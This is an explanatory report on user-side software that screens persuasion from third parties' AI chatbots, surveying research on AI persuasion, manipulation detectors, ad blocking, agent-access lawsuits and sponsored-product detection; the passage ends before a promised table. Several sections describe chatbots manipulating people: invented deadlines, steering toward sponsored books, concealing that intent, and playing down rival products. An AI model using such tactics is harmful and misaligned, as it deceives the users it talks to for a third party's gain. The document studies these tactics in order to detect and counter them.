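# User-side AI filters against persuasion by other parties' AI systems

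## What a user-side filter is and what it is meant to stop

A user-side filter is software that works for one person and screens the messages they receive from other parties' AI systems for signs of manipulation. Stores, campaigns and charities can now have a chatbot talk to every customer, voter or donor for as long as that person keeps talking. When the filter finds manipulation, it may warn the user, rewrite the message, block it or reply in the user's place.

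Suppose a shopper needs a washing machine for a small flat and opens a chat with a store's sales bot. The shopper's own assistant reads along in the same browser. The bot recommends a £640 model, gives its capacity and energy rating, says that most people in small flats choose it, and warns that the price goes up at midnight. The assistant checks these claims and finds that the capacity and rating are correct, but it finds no source for the claim about other customers. The price has not changed in five weeks, so the assistant shows a short note beside the chat saying that the deadline may not be real. The shopper can still buy the machine, which may well be the right one.

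Any such filter has to see the message, judge it and act on the judgment, and each step can fail independently. An assistant in a browser can read a web chat but may have no access to a phone call or the store's own app. A filter with full access may still mistake a true statement for a false one, and a correct judgment does little good if the user ignores the warning. The assistant in the example is a live monitor, the mildest kind of filter, which follows a conversation and warns the user but leaves every message unchanged.

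### Who runs the safeguard

The sales bot here is the persuader, a third party's AI system that tries to change what the user believes, buys or does. Parties other than the user could restrain it. The company that made the underlying model could train it not to deceive, and the platform that hosts the chat could ban false deadlines. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is mainly addressed to the developers and deployers of such systems. Its suggestions include instructing a model to write without manipulative tactics, deliberately attacking it to find its weak points, and training classifiers on its output.

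Such safeguards protect every user, including people who would never install anything. But they bind only the parties that adopt them, and a store that profits from the false deadline has little reason to do so. Burtell and Woodside (2023) add in *Artificial Influence* that developers release many models openly, so anyone with enough computing power can run one outside the maker's control. A user-side filter needs only the user's cooperation. Because it works without the other party's help, it has access to what the bot wrote but not to the instructions or the sales commission behind it.

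### Persuasion and manipulation

A user-side filter needs to target manipulation rather than all persuasion. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or actions through communication, including with good arguments, so a filter that flagged all of it would flag most of what salespeople, doctors and friends write. Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding its aim, misrepresenting facts or exploiting weaknesses in judgment.

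El-Sayed and colleagues make much the same distinction. Rational persuasion tries to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output tries to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. In the washing-machine chat, the energy rating is rational persuasion and the invented deadline is manipulation. The researchers see little risk in tailoring a message to the listener in itself. A bot that recommends a quiet machine to someone who has mentioned a sleeping baby, for example, is giving that person a relevant reason.

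The distinction matters to a filter because the same paper also separates harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. Outcomes depend on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and injure another who is already underweight. To judge outcomes, a filter would have to work out whether this shopper ought to buy this machine, and it would soon be making the shopper's decisions. It can avoid this by judging only how the bot argues. This is the best available answer to the worry that protecting people from persuasion means choosing their opinions for them. However, such a filter would let through honest advice that ends badly, such as a recommendation for a nutritious meal when the parent doesn't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

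El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is also "hard to sustain in practice", and give the case of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises a harder case, the selective use of facts. A sales bot can describe only the strengths of the £640 machine without writing a false sentence. The remark that most people in small flats choose it is also hard to classify, because if true, it is both evidence of a sort and pressure to conform.

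### How strong AI persuasion is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026, revised November 2026) reports the strongest measurements of AI persuasion so far. Its four preregistered experiments covered 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Each participant chatted with either a leading AI model or a human persuader, without learning which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten UK policy positions and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

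Besides ordinary participants, the human side included strong persuaders: the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 canvassers from a UK firm, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

AI was still more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers. Across the first two experiments, it moved attitudes by 13.9 points relative to the control group. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less than AI did. Coaching let the debaters practise against the same AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still moved attitudes 4.1 points less than AI. The canvassers moved them 5.9 points less. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers'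 firm had raised money for years. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasive effect across all the human and AI conditions. This agrees with an earlier experiment by the same lead author with nearly 77,000 UK participants (Oxford Internet Institute, *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*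 (2026) reports that the earlier experiment found factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size, though other work has found a larger effect from tailoring messages to a person's psychology.

This result poses a difficulty for a filter. The researchers had told the models in the policy experiments to persuade by providing information, so the figures measure the effect of fact-heavy advocacy and don't show how much flattery or false urgency would add. Insofar as the facts were true and fairly chosen, the AI was using what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, and a filter that targets manipulation should not have flagged it. Neither paper settles whether volume alone can become a form of manipulation when claims arrive faster than anyone can weigh them.

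Checking facts is one clear use for a user-side filter, because participants could hardly tell when a persuader's facts were wrong. Their sense that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People also often fail to notice paid steering. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that if audiences cannot screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on whoever builds and deploys the persuader. A user-side filter is meant to give audiences back the ability to screen, and it can check a claim about hospital waiting times without taking a view on how to fund hospitals.

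The effects also fade. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. A single chat about policy may therefore have little lasting effect for a filter to prevent. Purchases and donations are different because the money is gone by the time the persuasion wears off. Persuaders that return every week may also have different effects, which these experiments did not test. The participants were paid volunteers who stayed for a median of 14 minutes in the policy conversations, which is more attention than most sales bots will get.

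### Counting a filter's mistakes

Four terms help describe how well a filter sorts messages. The base rate is the share of incoming messages that are manipulative. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the filter catches. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning or block on a harmless message. Precision is the share of the filter's alarms that are correct. The counts below are an invented example for a filter that reads 1,000 messages.

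| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The filter catches 45 of the 50, a recall of 90%, and it raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless messages. Both figures look respectable. Yet only 45 of its 140 alarms are correct, so precision is 32% and a user who trusts the warnings will be wrong two times in three. The general relation is:

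precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If half of all messages were manipulative, the same filter would have a precision of 90%. Researchers often test classifiers on collections in which about half the items are ones the classifier should catch. The share of manipulative messages in a person's inbox is probably much smaller, though nobody has a good figure for it.

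### Where the idea came from

The proposal is about ten years old and began with cars and drones. Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for "AI Guardians", second-layer systems that would check whether operational AI stayed within the law and its programmers' guidelines. Most of these guardians would answer to manufacturers, companies, courts or regulators. Only one kind, the "ethics bot", would follow the individual user's values, inferring them from past behaviour and steering the user's own devices accordingly. None of the guardians would screen incoming persuasion. But the article also argues that a guardian can be simpler than the system it watches, as a household circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring, and later proposals depend on this argument.

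Beth Barnes applied the idea to persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), proposing machine-learning systems that distinguish manipulative content from informative content, which individuals would use to filter what they read and watch. One suggested tool was a browser extension that would edit text and video to keep the ideas and remove the charisma. Barnes thought people would need to adopt trustworthy filters before persuasive systems became strong and common, because whoever controlled those systems could then co-opt any effort to certify what is truthful. Barnes also warned that fear of manipulation by someone else's AI could lead people to admit only content that matches their ideology, for themselves and for their children. This is a good reason for caution, since a filter would make such selection easy. Burtell and Woodside later briefly described a version that would notify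 the reader when it detects deceptive language from another AI system.

A working prototype, the "Manipulation Fuse", followed in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024). It is a language model that reads another model's answer and decides whether it contains false or misleading information, so that software can block the answer or attach a warning. The researchers first had people play a quiz with AI-written hints, some of them misleading, and the players followed 459 of 1,373 misleading hints. They then tested the fuse on 140 quiz hints, of which human annotators had judged 72 misleading. The two best models, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, caught 100% and 93% of these, but about a third of the hints each model flagged were not misleading (precision of 0.66 and 0.68).

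The classifier achieved its high recall when it also read the original prompt behind each hint, and for most of the misleading hints that prompt openly instructed a model to deceive. Recall was substantially lower without the prompts, and no store will give its bot's instructions to a shopper's assistant. The precision figures are in one way better than they look, because nearly all the false alarms were on hints that a model had tried and failed to make misleading. On plainly truthful hints, each of the two models erred only twice in 40 judgments. But with that 5% false-alarm rate and a base rate of 5%, the formula above shows that about half of all alarms would be wrong even if recall were perfect. Wilczyński and colleagues considered recall the crucial measure because a missed manipulation can do far more damage than a needless warning. That is reasonable for one message, but less so for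 someone who gets warnings all day. The team presented the fuse as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes the most extensive filter, a personal model that learns to emulate one user's values and screens all of that user's messages for scams and propaganda. The idea came partly from Gwern's great-aunt, who had stopped trusting herself with phone scammers and let her daughter screen every call. The daughter was in effect a user-side filter, but the arrangement also blocked legitimate calls, including Gwern's, which repeatedly reached a full voicemail box.

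Researchers first tested such filters with real users in 2026. *LLM Wardens* (2026), one of these trials, identifies false positives as the main obstacle to deployment.

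## How a filter gets to see the message: what ad blocking shows

A filter can judge only the messages it can read, and the companies that send them may not want it to read any. The makers of ad blockers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, against opposition from websites that lose money on every blocked advert. Ad blockers also run in browsers, and the biggest browser maker, Google, earns most of its income from advertising.

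### How an ad blocker works

When someone opens a news article, the browser fetches a document from the newspaper's server. That document lists other files to fetch, such as photographs, fonts and small programs called scripts. Adverts usually come from advertising companies' servers, and the browser requests each one separately.

An ad blocker checks each request a web page makes before the browser sends it. It compares the request with a filter list, a long text file of rules that volunteers write and update, of which the best known is EasyList. The rule `/banner-ads/*`, for example, matches any request whose address contains that folder name. Other rules name an advertising company's server, or apply only to scripts or to a particular site. When a rule matches, the blocker cancels the request, so the advert never downloads and the advertising company doesn't learn of the visit. Exception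 rules, which begin with `@@`, let through requests that a page needs in order to work.

Some adverts come from the newspaper's own server along with the article, so there is no separate request to cancel. The list has hiding rules for these adverts. The rule `##.sponsored-box`, for example, makes the browser hide every element that the page's code labels "sponsored-box". The advert still downloads, but the reader doesn't see it.

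In either case, the blocker never analyses the advert's content. Volunteers inspect the page and list where its adverts come from and the names the page's code gives them, and the software then only compares strings of characters. This is fast, and mistakes are easy to repair because one corrected rule fixes the page for everyone who uses the list. The blocker also doesn't assess honesty, so it removes truthful adverts along with fraudulent ones.

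### How websites and browser makers responded

A website can refuse readers who block its adverts. Typically, a script adds an empty element with a name that filter lists target, then checks a moment later whether it is still there. If it is gone, the site covers the article with a demand to switch off the blocker or pay. Zhu and colleagues compared how pages behave with and without a blocker, and reported in 2018 that 30.5% of 10,000 leading websites reacted to one, sometimes in ways the visitor could not see. The volunteers who maintain the filter lists write rules against the detecting script, the site changes the script, and the cycle repeats.

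A live monitor would mostly avoid detection because it removes nothing from the page. If it shows its warnings in the browser's own side panel, the site's scripts have little to detect. A filter that deletes or rewrites sentences changes the page, so the site can detect it much as it detects an ad blocker.

Browser makers have more power than any single site, since they decide what an extension (a small add-on program) may do. Under Chrome's older rules, a blocker's own code could examine each request and decide whether to cancel it. Manifest V3, Google's newer rulebook for extensions, took that ability away from ordinary extensions. A blocker now gives the browser rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Chrome guarantees each extension room for 30,000 built-in rules, with more available from a shared pool. Google argued that the change was safer and faster, since an extension no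 longer has to watch every request to block some of them. Critics pointed to Google's advertising business. In 2025 Google finished switching off extensions written for the old rules, including the full version of the popular blocker uBlock Origin. Firefox kept the older method.

The measured damage is smaller than the critics feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the old and new versions of four widely used blockers on ad-supported websites and found no statistically significant loss in their ability to block adverts or trackers. This is reassuring about the adverts in use at the time, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a blocker can react when advertisers try something new. Running its own code on each request helped a blocker most in those cases.

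People have kept using ad blockers. The ad-filtering company eyeo estimated that they had about 912 million users worldwide in 2023, though it has a commercial interest in a high count and the figure is now three years old.

Manifest V3 matters less for a filter that reads conversations than for an ad blocker, because the filter needs to read the text on the page rather than cancel requests. Chrome still allows this if the user grants permission, though Google could change that. The filter may also send the text to a server to be evaluated.

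The response that matters most for AI persuasion is merging, where the site puts an advert into the content before sending it instead of leaving the browser to fetch the advert. In 2024 YouTube began testing adverts inserted into the video stream, so that the browser receives both as one flow of data. Facebook has long sent adverts from the same servers as friends' posts, and it has broken up the word "Sponsored" in the page's code so that people can read the label but a simple rule cannot match it.

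### Promotion inside a sentence

A language model can merge advertising with other content at the level of the sentence. A generated native ad is paid promotion that a model writes into an otherwise ordinary answer. The answer comes from one address as one stream of text, and a sentence praising a hotel can appear in the same paragraph as one giving its check-in time. Blocking the address would remove the whole answer. A hiding rule can't isolate the promotion either, because the page's code marks both sentences the same way.

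*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a live monitor on a case of this kind. A chatbot helped participants plan a week in Paris and at one point offered two real hotels. The researchers had instructed it to describe one warmly in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more per night and had lower Google ratings. Nobody had paid for the praise, but paid praise would look identical.

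A list of blocked addresses could not catch that paragraph. The evidence is partly in its lopsided wording and partly in the ratings and prices that the chatbot left out. A filter has to read the answer, as detectors for generated ads do, and may also have to look up missing facts. Where a chatbot's maker puts paid text in a separate, labelled box, the old hiding rules should still work. The ad blocker's method therefore works only on labelled promotion, and users need far more help with the unlabelled kind.

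A filter that reads the chatbot's message also loses the ad blocker's neutrality, because it has to make some judgment about how the chatbot argues. A volunteer who adds an ad server to a blocklist doesn't have to decide whether a hotel deserves its praise.

### Where a filter can sit

The mail program is the easiest place for a filter to see messages. A filter there has the full text of each message after decryption, the sender's address, the links, the record of the servers the message passed through, and years of earlier correspondence to compare it with. It also has time to analyze the message, since users don't expect an email to appear within a second. It can no longer see the exchange once the user clicks a link and starts talking to a sales bot on a website.

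A browser extension can follow that conversation because it reads the page after the browser has decrypted it. It can also place a note next to the chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that imitates this arrangement. After each turn, the monitor passed the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate classifier, which looked for five kinds of dark pattern (tactics that steer users against their own interests). If the classifier found one, an animated dog beside the chat barked and showed a short prompt, while the chatbot's reply stayed unchanged.

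However, that prototype ran inside the researchers' own web page. A real extension would have to find the chat window in the code of thousands of unfamiliar sites and keep finding it after each redesign. The prototype also processed only the text of the exchange, so it could detect that one hotel got three sentences and the other got one, but it had no access to the Google ratings. An extension also works only in its own browser, so it can't read the chat once the shopper switches to the store's app.

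Messages in closed apps like these are hard to filter. They are encrypted between the app and the store, so a filter on the home network can detect which server the phone connects to and roughly how much data passes, but it cannot read the messages. The remaining option is to get the text from the operating system, which draws every app's text on the screen. Android has accessibility services, made for software such as screen readers for blind people, that can pass the text in one app's window to another program. Apple gives ordinary iPhone apps no comparable access, so a filter of this kind on an iPhone would depend largely on Apple.

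A filter can also read screenshots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier detector, AutoBot, that finds dark patterns in pictures of a website without access to its code and uses a model small enough to notify people in real time. But a screenshot misses whatever the user has scrolled past, and an app can block screenshots, as many banking apps do. Permission to read the whole screen is also a lot to grant, since it covers the user's bank balance and private messages as well as the sales bot's messages.

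Voice calls are even harder to filter because they contain no text. A filter has to capture the sound, transcribe it and judge it while the caller keeps talking, and transcription errors can lead it to misjudge the call. Phone makers reserve most access to call audio for their own software, and in some places the law requires everyone on a call to agree to a recording. Even a correct warning is hard to deliver to someone who is holding the phone to one ear and trying to be polite.

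The remaining place is a gateway, where the user's own AI agent receives messages first and selects which ones to pass on. Gwern's great-aunt had a human gateway in her daughter, who took all her calls. A gateway can hold a message until it has checked it, and can compare Tuesday's email with Thursday's chat from the same store. It misses anything a persuader sends directly to the user.

With a gateway, the persuader also talks directly to the agent, which creates a difficulty that the other positions mostly avoid. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents themselves fell for dark patterns on test websites. The agent may also receive different messages from the ones its user would have received. If a sales bot shows false deadlines only to human shoppers, the store will appear honest to an agent that visits for a shopper.

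### On the user's device or on a company's server

Wherever the filter picks up the text, some computer has to run the model that analyses it. The classifier in *AI Watchdog* was Llama-3.3-70B, a model with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. At the usual two bytes each, these take up 140 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 35 gigabytes, which is still more memory than any ordinary phone and most laptops have. The researchers ran the model on their own server so that people with any computer could take part.

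The researchers would have preferred to run the filter on the user's machine, mainly for privacy. They chose from nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that a smaller one could later run there. A filter that follows a conversation reads both sides of it, including what the user confides to the chatbot. The researchers cite a survey in which 82% of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

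A lawsuit has made public how one commercial product divides work between device and server. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group and four other organisations submitted to an appeals court, describes Comet's design. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates with a shop's server. The Assistant works inside the browser and reads what the browser has already displayed. When a task requires it, the Assistant sends the user's instructions, information about the page and possibly some browsing history to Perplexity's servers, where larger models determine the next step. The user's password stays on the device.

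The brief supports Perplexity and calls the page information "limited". *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court described it more specifically, as screenshots of the browser view. A screenshot of a shop's page may include the user's name, address and recent orders. Each shop already has its own share of that information, but a server-based filter would collect it from every shop the user visits. It would also record which sales tactics the user encountered and gave in to, and the combined data would be very useful to a persuader.

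A server can run stronger models than the user's device and update them the day a new tactic appears. Checking facts also nearly always means going online. The assistant in the washing-machine example needed five weeks of prices to show that the midnight deadline was doubtful, and no phone stores those for every product. Either option could be faster, because analysis on the device avoids the trip across the network, but a large model on a weak processor may take longer than the trip would. For a live monitor in a written chat, a delay of a second or two does little harm, since the message is already on the screen. A filter that blocks messages holds up the conversation while it works, and on a voice call a late warning may be useless.

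A mixed design looks like the most practical choice for now. A small model on the device reads everything and sends only doubtful passages to a server, similar to how Chrome's scam detection works. For example, it can send a claim about a price for checking without sending the rest of the chat. However, the filter cannot catch a manipulation that the small model misses, because the server never receives it.

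### Whether a site may shut out the user's agent

All of this depends on the store tolerating the user's software. Amazon has been trying to keep Comet's Assistant out since 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, the company put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, written for Amazon that October, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop entering the store covertly.

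Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that the customers' permission made no difference. On that reading, a store could use anti-hacking law against the maker of almost any assistant that a shopper lets into their account.

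The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that to "access" a computer means to enter it. The law applies to persons who do so, and the Assistant is a tool, so it was the user who entered Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, but they did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges contrasted this with an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block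 Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the order "would impair consumer choice".

The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and this law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But it was only a preliminary ruling on who would probably win on the evidence so far, and it depended heavily on how Comet works. Cooley warns that an agent runs a greater legal risk if it doesn't use the user's computer as a relay. A live monitor that only reads a page the user has opened does much less than the Assistant, which also clicks and buys, so it should be legally safer. A gateway on a company's server that logs in to the store and collects the messages itself looks more like Power Ventures. The law thus gives filter makers a reason besides privacy to keep their software on the user's machine.

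The court did not decide whether Amazon can enforce its terms of service instead. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the Assistant out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so the hacking claims could return if Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's.

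The August ruling does not require stores to let agents in, and Amazon still uses technical barriers. In September it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that Muse cannot see passwords. Requiring agents to identify themselves is a reasonable security measure, but it also makes it easy for stores to block them or treat them differently from human customers. According to Constantin, Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages, but some shoppers would want a filter for exactly that reason.

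Shoppers who sent Meta's Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". This wording suggests that Amazon could hold the customer responsible as well as Meta. If the courts uphold such terms, a store could extend them to assistants that only read pages alongside the shopper, and close the accounts of customers who use one.

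## Finding paid promotion inside an AI's answer

A filter that can read a chatbot's answer must still work out whether anyone paid for the recommendations in it. The difficulty depends on whether the chatbot's maker puts adverts beside the answer or inside it.

### Where chatbots put adverts today

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a labelled advert below the answer. The advertising system runs separately from the chat model, advertisers cannot alter or rank anything in the answer, and ChatGPT cannot see the advert unless the user shares it. OpenAI accepts no political adverts and shows no adverts near conversations about personal health or politics. Each advert has its own headline, description, image and link, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*,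 so an ad blocker's hiding rule should be able to remove it. By October the adverts had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers.

Adverts are harder to distinguish from the rest of the answer in Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promises clear labels there. But *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test of adverts that appear under the word "Sponsored" but otherwise look like ordinary answer text and links. Another test, described in Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, mixed paid and unpaid products. Schwartz has covered search engines for years, yet he could not tell from screenshots whether the items under "All products" were adverts.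 Google also plans to bring adverts to its Gemini app, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads* cites a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had discussed including sponsored content in answers, so that a question about mascara might bring up the beauty chain Sephora. AdGuard makes ad blockers, so it has an interest in alarming readers. OpenAI has since promised that adverts will not influence answers, but outsiders can't easily check this because a biased answer may look just like an honest one.

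Advertisers would have good reason to pay for a place in the answer. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked volunteers' browsing after ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini recommended a brand they had not recently looked at. In the following week, 7.2% searched Google for that brand, compared with 2.9% in comparable earlier weeks. The study is observational, its authors work for a company that sells this kind of measurement, and nobody had paid for the recommendations.

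OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces Sponsored Agents, which the company has also been testing since September. A user who clicks an advert can start a labelled chat with a business's own agent, separate from the original conversation. The label already discloses the payment, so a filter doesn't need to detect it, but it can still examine how the agent argues.

### How promotion inside an answer changes choices

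*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best measurement of promotion within a chatbot's advice. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US for two preregistered experiments. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so those books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

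One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these four groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of those three groups also got an advance warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. For another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the steering.

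| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average participant score. Each score is the share of books the participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, and participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

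People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade. The neutral chatbot is the condition closest to ChatGPT's current adverts, which don't change the wording of the answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its adverts should steer people far less than the 61.2% figure suggests.

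With labels and a warning, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. The rate was 5.7 points lower than without them, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experiment had about 400 people per group and was designed to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a small effect. The labels did not change how the chatbot argued, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't apply it to the advice. A filter that only adds the word "Sponsored" may be just as weak. It might do better to point out what the chatbot is doing, for example that it has found fault with every book except one.

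When the chatbot hid its intent to persuade, the share of choices that were sponsored fell by 20.5 percentage points, but it was still nearly twice the share on the search page. This drop is an example of evasion cost, although the chatbot was hiding its intent from people, not from a filter.

Most participants who failed to identify the promoted books had not noticed any steering. Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported steering, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed steering, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. A filter might therefore help just by warning users that they might be being steered and leaving them to find the promoted product. However, the people who noticed on their own were probably more attentive than those who would need the filter.

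It is less clear whether the steering hurt anyone. Participants could exchange their chosen book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Steering someone from one suitable novel to another does little harm, and these results would hardly justify blocking the recommendation. The harm could be great if the product were an expensive loan, but the experiments covered only eBooks and a single session. The drop after disclosure shows that some people would have wanted to know about the sponsorship, which is an argument for telling them.

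In the transcripts, the persuading chatbot nearly always praised the sponsored book, using superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often than for other books. But the tactics most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly and briefly. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and still 29 words longer when the chatbot was hiding its intent. A filter that looks only for praise would miss the part of the promotion that consists of playing down the other books.

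### How the detectors work

The main detectors of generated native ads come from a group of German universities. For the first detector, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues sent 4,868 commercial search queries to two AI search engines, YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, and collected 11,303 answers (*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, 2024). They then had GPT-4 write adverts into copies of these answers. They kept 6,041 copies in which only one sentence had changed, and published the whole collection as the Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 dataset.

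They used it to train two small language models, MiniLM and MPNet, on pairs of neighbouring sentences. One pair joins a sentence containing an advert to its neighbour, and another joins the same neighbour to the original sentence without the advert. From thousands of such pairs, the model learns to recognise promotional wording and sentences that fit badly with their surroundings. On a test set that mixed all topics, MPNet caught 97% of the adverts with a precision of 0.98. GPT-4, given no training examples, caught 77%, and fewer than half of its detections were correct.

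Some of those false alarms were not clearly mistakes. Three people reviewed 50 of them, and in 26 cases the majority agreed with GPT-4 that the text was advertising, although the researchers had inserted none. When a query names a brand, the search engine often draws on the company's own website and picks up its tone. Schmidt and colleagues consider such alarms correct for an ad blocker. That is reasonable if the filter labels the text "promotional wording", but the filter has no evidence for the label "paid". It detects a style of writing, which a company can get into an answer without paying the chatbot's maker.

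A larger collection, Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, contains 44,727 answers from four AI search engines, 13,996 of them with adverts. The products and their selling points came from real sponsored search results, and several language models wrote the adverts. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, used this collection to compare sentence-pair detectors with a newer method, token tagging. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technique of having a model look up documents before it answers.)

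A token tagger labels every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer as product, advertiser, other advertising text or ordinary text. In the invented sentence "The QuietWash 7 from Harlow Appliances barely makes a sound", inserted into advice on washing machines, the tagger should mark "QuietWash 7" as the product, "Harlow Appliances" as the advertiser and the remaining words as other advertising text. A filter can use these labels to find where the advert starts and ends. The tagger can also use clues from anywhere in the answer, whereas a sentence-pair detector works with two sentences at a time.

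### When advertisers change their style

Heineking and colleagues trained their detectors on the adverts in the 2025 collection, then tested them on adverts in styles new to the detectors. An overt advert praises the product openly, while a covert one mentions it discreetly, perhaps as one option among several. An emotional advert appeals to feelings, while a rational one lists features such as price or battery life. They rewrote the 1,904 test adverts in each combination of these styles, first with the language models that had written the originals and then with newer ones. They kept the products, queries and surrounding answers the same.

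Covert rational adverts were the hardest for most detectors. The table gives each detector's recall.

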